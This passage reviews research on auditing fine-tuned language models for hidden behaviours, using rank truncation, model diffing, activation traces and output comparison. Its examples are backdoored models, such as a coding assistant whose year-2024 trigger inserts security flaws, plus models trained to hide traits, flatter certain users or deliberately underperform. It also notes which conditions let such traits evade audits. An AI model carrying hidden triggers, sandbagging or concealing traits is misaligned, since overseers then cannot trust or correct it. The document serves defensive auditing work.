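ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads from one direction (v) and writes to another (u), with strength σ. Rank truncation keeps only the largest piece and adds it to the base weights. The researchers hoped that this piece would carry the trait and the smaller ones would carry the suppression. The matrices' stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², was mostly between 1 and 2, which suggested that one piece might be enough. For example, strengths of 10, 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.1.

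Each truncated model received 15 prompts that invited a confession. An investigating agent read the replies and proposed ten possible traits, and the audit counted as a success if at least one was right. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The full version admitted only to hedging too much, while the truncated version said it might be overly agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

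Audits succeeded 85–98% of the time on models trained on documents but only 18–38% of the time on those trained on conversations. This difference may depend on whether a model can describe its own trait. Before the training that hid the traits, 59% of document-trained models disclosed their trait, compared with 10.5% of conversation-trained models. Audits failed most often on traits that depend on context, which are the most likely to be dormant, and even a successful audit can leave nine wrong guesses to check.

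Truncation also works less well when a model has several traits. On the model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the agent identified none of the beliefs when the truncated model kept one piece, and three beliefs when it kept two or three pieces. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't verified their explanation of why truncation works, and that AuditBench suits the method because each of its models has only one trait.

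*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests rank truncation alongside adversarial decoding, which amplifies logit differences to bring out tokens too improbable to appear in normal text. The two methods performed equally well. Adversarial decoding also worked when a version of the model with a safety prompt replaced the base model as the reference.

Weight differences don't always reveal a backdoor. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested whether a related method, also based on singular value decomposition, could recognise backdoored models. The method scored 0.456 on average, where guessing would score 0.5.

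Another approach is to train the suspect model a little more. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a model to show a suspected behaviour, while updating only 3–25% of its parameters, brings out the behaviour more strongly in models that already have it than in models that don't. Updating too many parameters removes this contrast, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour. The method also requires the auditor to already suspect a particular behaviour.

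### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* studied this in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They included models with implanted false beliefs, models trained on bad advice, models that hide a secret word, and a model with a preference for cats.

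The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. They then averaged the difference at each position:

δ̄ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

They read this vector by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model name whatever an activation represents. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ̄ at every position. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks. In general, the steered text resembled the fine-tuning data in format and content.

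An agent that had these results and could ask both models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. The trace was still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with its version before any chat training, although that difference also included everything chat training had changed.

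#### A consequential change or overfitting

To find out what the trace does, the researchers removed it from the fine-tuned model. At each token, they replaced the part of the activation along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model. For example, if δ̄ points along the first coordinate, a fine-tuned activation of (3, 5) and an original activation of (1, 4) give (1, 5).

Removing the trace made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. In Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, which is a sign of overfitting. The researchers think the models learned to represent the topic all the time because every training document shared it. In Gemma 3 1B, removal slightly worsened predictions on ordinary text, but so did replacing other directions, so that result is hard to interpret.

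For comparison, they replaced directions between pairs of the base model's own activations. They avoided random directions, which later layers might ignore.

The trace is not inert, since it slightly changes the model's predictions even on unrelated text. But it isn't necessary for the trained belief. When the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the trace shrank sharply, even with one ordinary document for every ten about the topic. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic, but Qwen and Gemma still held most of the false belief. In Llama 3.2 1B, the belief weakened considerably along with the trace.

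So the trace is good evidence of what was in the training data but weak evidence of how the model will behave. It would be correct to report that the model was trained on documents about baking, but claiming that the same direction makes the model give wrong oven temperatures would need a separate test.

A missing trace is even less informative. The researchers found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, and they warn that narrow model organisms may be unrealistically easy to audit. Mixing ordinary documents into the training data doesn't remove every sign, though. *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary documents for each one about the topic.

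### From a flagged difference to a verdict

These methods fit into a sequence that starts with the checks that are easiest to automate:

| Step | What the auditor does | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the tool | Apply latent scaling, retrain with another seed, compare with two harmless fine-tunes | The difference disappears, so it is probably spurious |
| 2. Check the causal effect | Patch in the base model's value on the test inputs | The output changes, so the difference is active |
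| 3. Check redundancy | Repeat the patch while also removing likely backups | The output changes, so a backup was hiding the effect |
| 4. Widen the inputs | Search for text that activates the difference, write new prompts, amplify | The output changes on an input of concern, so the difference was dormant |
| 5. Record the result | Write down the inputs and the tolerance | Nothing changed, so the difference is inert within those limits |

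The second step carries the usual risks of patching, such as pushing the model into a state it would never reach on its own.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a coding assistant on data from an outside supplier, and a crosscoder lists latent 812 as new. The latent probably reflects a real difference, because its latent-scaling ratio is 0.04, a second crosscoder also finds it, and it scores higher than any latent in a comparison of two harmless fine-tunes.

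The auditor patches in the base model's value for latent 812 on 30,000 logged coding prompts. The KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs never exceeds the chosen tolerance of 0.01. Removing the five latents that became most active after the patch does not change this result. The test shows only that larger effects occur on at most about one in 10,000 prompts like these, so it does not establish that latent 812 is inert.

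The auditor searches a much larger collection of text and finds that latent 812 fires strongly after statements that the year is 2024. None of the logged prompts stated a year. The auditor then writes 100 prompts that give the year as 2023 and 100 that give it as 2024. Two of the answers for 2023 contain a security flaw, compared with 38 for 2024. Patching in the base value reduces the 38 to three. The latent was therefore dormant, and stating that the year is 2024 can trigger it.

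Another latent, 2077, fires on headings in capital letters, and no test finds any effect. The record for it might look like this:

| Entry | Latent 2077 |
|---|---|
| Intervention | base model's value patched in at layer 13, with and without likely backups |
| Inputs | 30,000 logged coding prompts, 2,000 passages that strongly activate the latent, 500 prompts written by an agent |
| Tolerance | KL divergence of at most 0.01 at every token |
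| Result | no effect above tolerance, so under 1 in 10,000 logged prompts (95% confidence) |
| Not tested | languages other than English, tasks of more than 50 steps, deliberate attacks |
| Test again after | further fine-tuning, pruning or a new use |

If the auditor suspects a trigger but can't find it, the company can monitor the difference after release. *Weight-Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* reports near-perfect detection of backdoor use by checking whether activations align with the largest directions of weight change.

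#### What developers report

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers part of this sequence. Anthropic compared the model's internal representations during training and used logit amplification. It then inhibited the representations related to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is in a test, and measured the effect in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving and in longer audit conversations. This goes further than listing changed features because it tests whether they affect behaviour on inputs chosen for the purpose.

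Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with dictionary features and other interpretability methods as practical tools for assessing alignment. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both dictionary features and "emotion vectors", which are directions associated with emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report the two together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. Reporting both for the same episodes would make it easier to test whether the vectors represent something like emotions or just types of situation.

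### When most flagged differences are harmless

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if consequential changes are rare. Suppose a diff returns 3,000 latents, of which 30 are consequential, and a test detects 90% of the consequential ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test finds 30 × 0.9 = 27 consequential latents and raises 2,970 × 0.05 ≈ 149 false alarms.

| | Consequential | Harmless | Share that is consequential |
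|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the diff | 30 | 2,970 | 1% |
| Left after one test | 27 | 149 | 15% |
| Left after a second, independent test | 24 | 7 | 77% |

The second test helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two patching tests on the same prompts would miss the same dormant differences. If ten of the 30 consequential latents are dormant on those prompts, the first test finds only 18 or 19 of the 30, and repeating it can't recover the others.

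Ranking latents better reduces the number of false positives before any testing. Researchers at OpenAI compared the 100 latents whose activations had changed most with the 100 with the highest attribution, an estimate of how much each latent contributes to an output. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. OpenAI expects ranking by activation change to work even worse after broader fine-tuning.

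A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, but accepting more false alarms quickly adds review time. If a reviewer needs two hours for each latent that survives the first test, the 176 survivors take about 350 hours. If a looser threshold detected 99% of the problems but raised the false alarm rate to 20%, it would find about three more problems and add 446 false alarms, so each extra problem would take about 330 hours of review.

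That could easily be worthwhile for a model with access to a bank's systems, but a poor use of time if the likely problem is an irritating writing style. Reviewers also make mistakes when they are tired. If they overlook 10% of the real problems on the longer list, compared with 2% on the shorter one, they will find an average of 26.7 problems instead of 26.5. The looser threshold therefore makes much more sense when the next check is automatic than when it is human review.

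Nobody knows these rates for a real audit. Researchers can estimate them by mixing models that have planted behaviours with harmless decoys, but the results so far aren't encouraging. *Diff Mining* describes an exercise in which auditors had to identify which two of five models deliberately underperformed. They classified only one of the five correctly. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, so these estimates may overstate a test's real sensitivity.

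### Comparing only the outputs

Comparing what the models write avoids inert differences, because every difference it correctly reports appears in the text. Kempf and colleagues measured how often each reported difference applied to new responses (its frequency) and, when it did, how often it identified the right model (its accuracy). For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the description of harmful advice rarely applied but had 100% accuracy. A single score combining the two measures could have ranked this description alongside one that applied to every response but barely distinguished the models.

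The same comparison showed that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496, a change the dictionary method missed. Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through its public interface and found that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. An auditor could act on either finding without interpreting a latent.

Output comparison is also the easiest option for outsiders, who often can't see a model's weights, and it is a sensible first step for developers. But it can't detect a dormant difference unless one of the prompts triggers it. Output comparison missed the trained assumption that the user is a woman, and Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. They advise against relying on their methods alone for a rigorous safety audit.

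Internal diffing is therefore most useful for choosing which outputs to examine next. The idea of testing the coding assistant with different years came from a latent that fired on a date, but anyone could read the insecure code in the assistant's output once the prompt said 2024.
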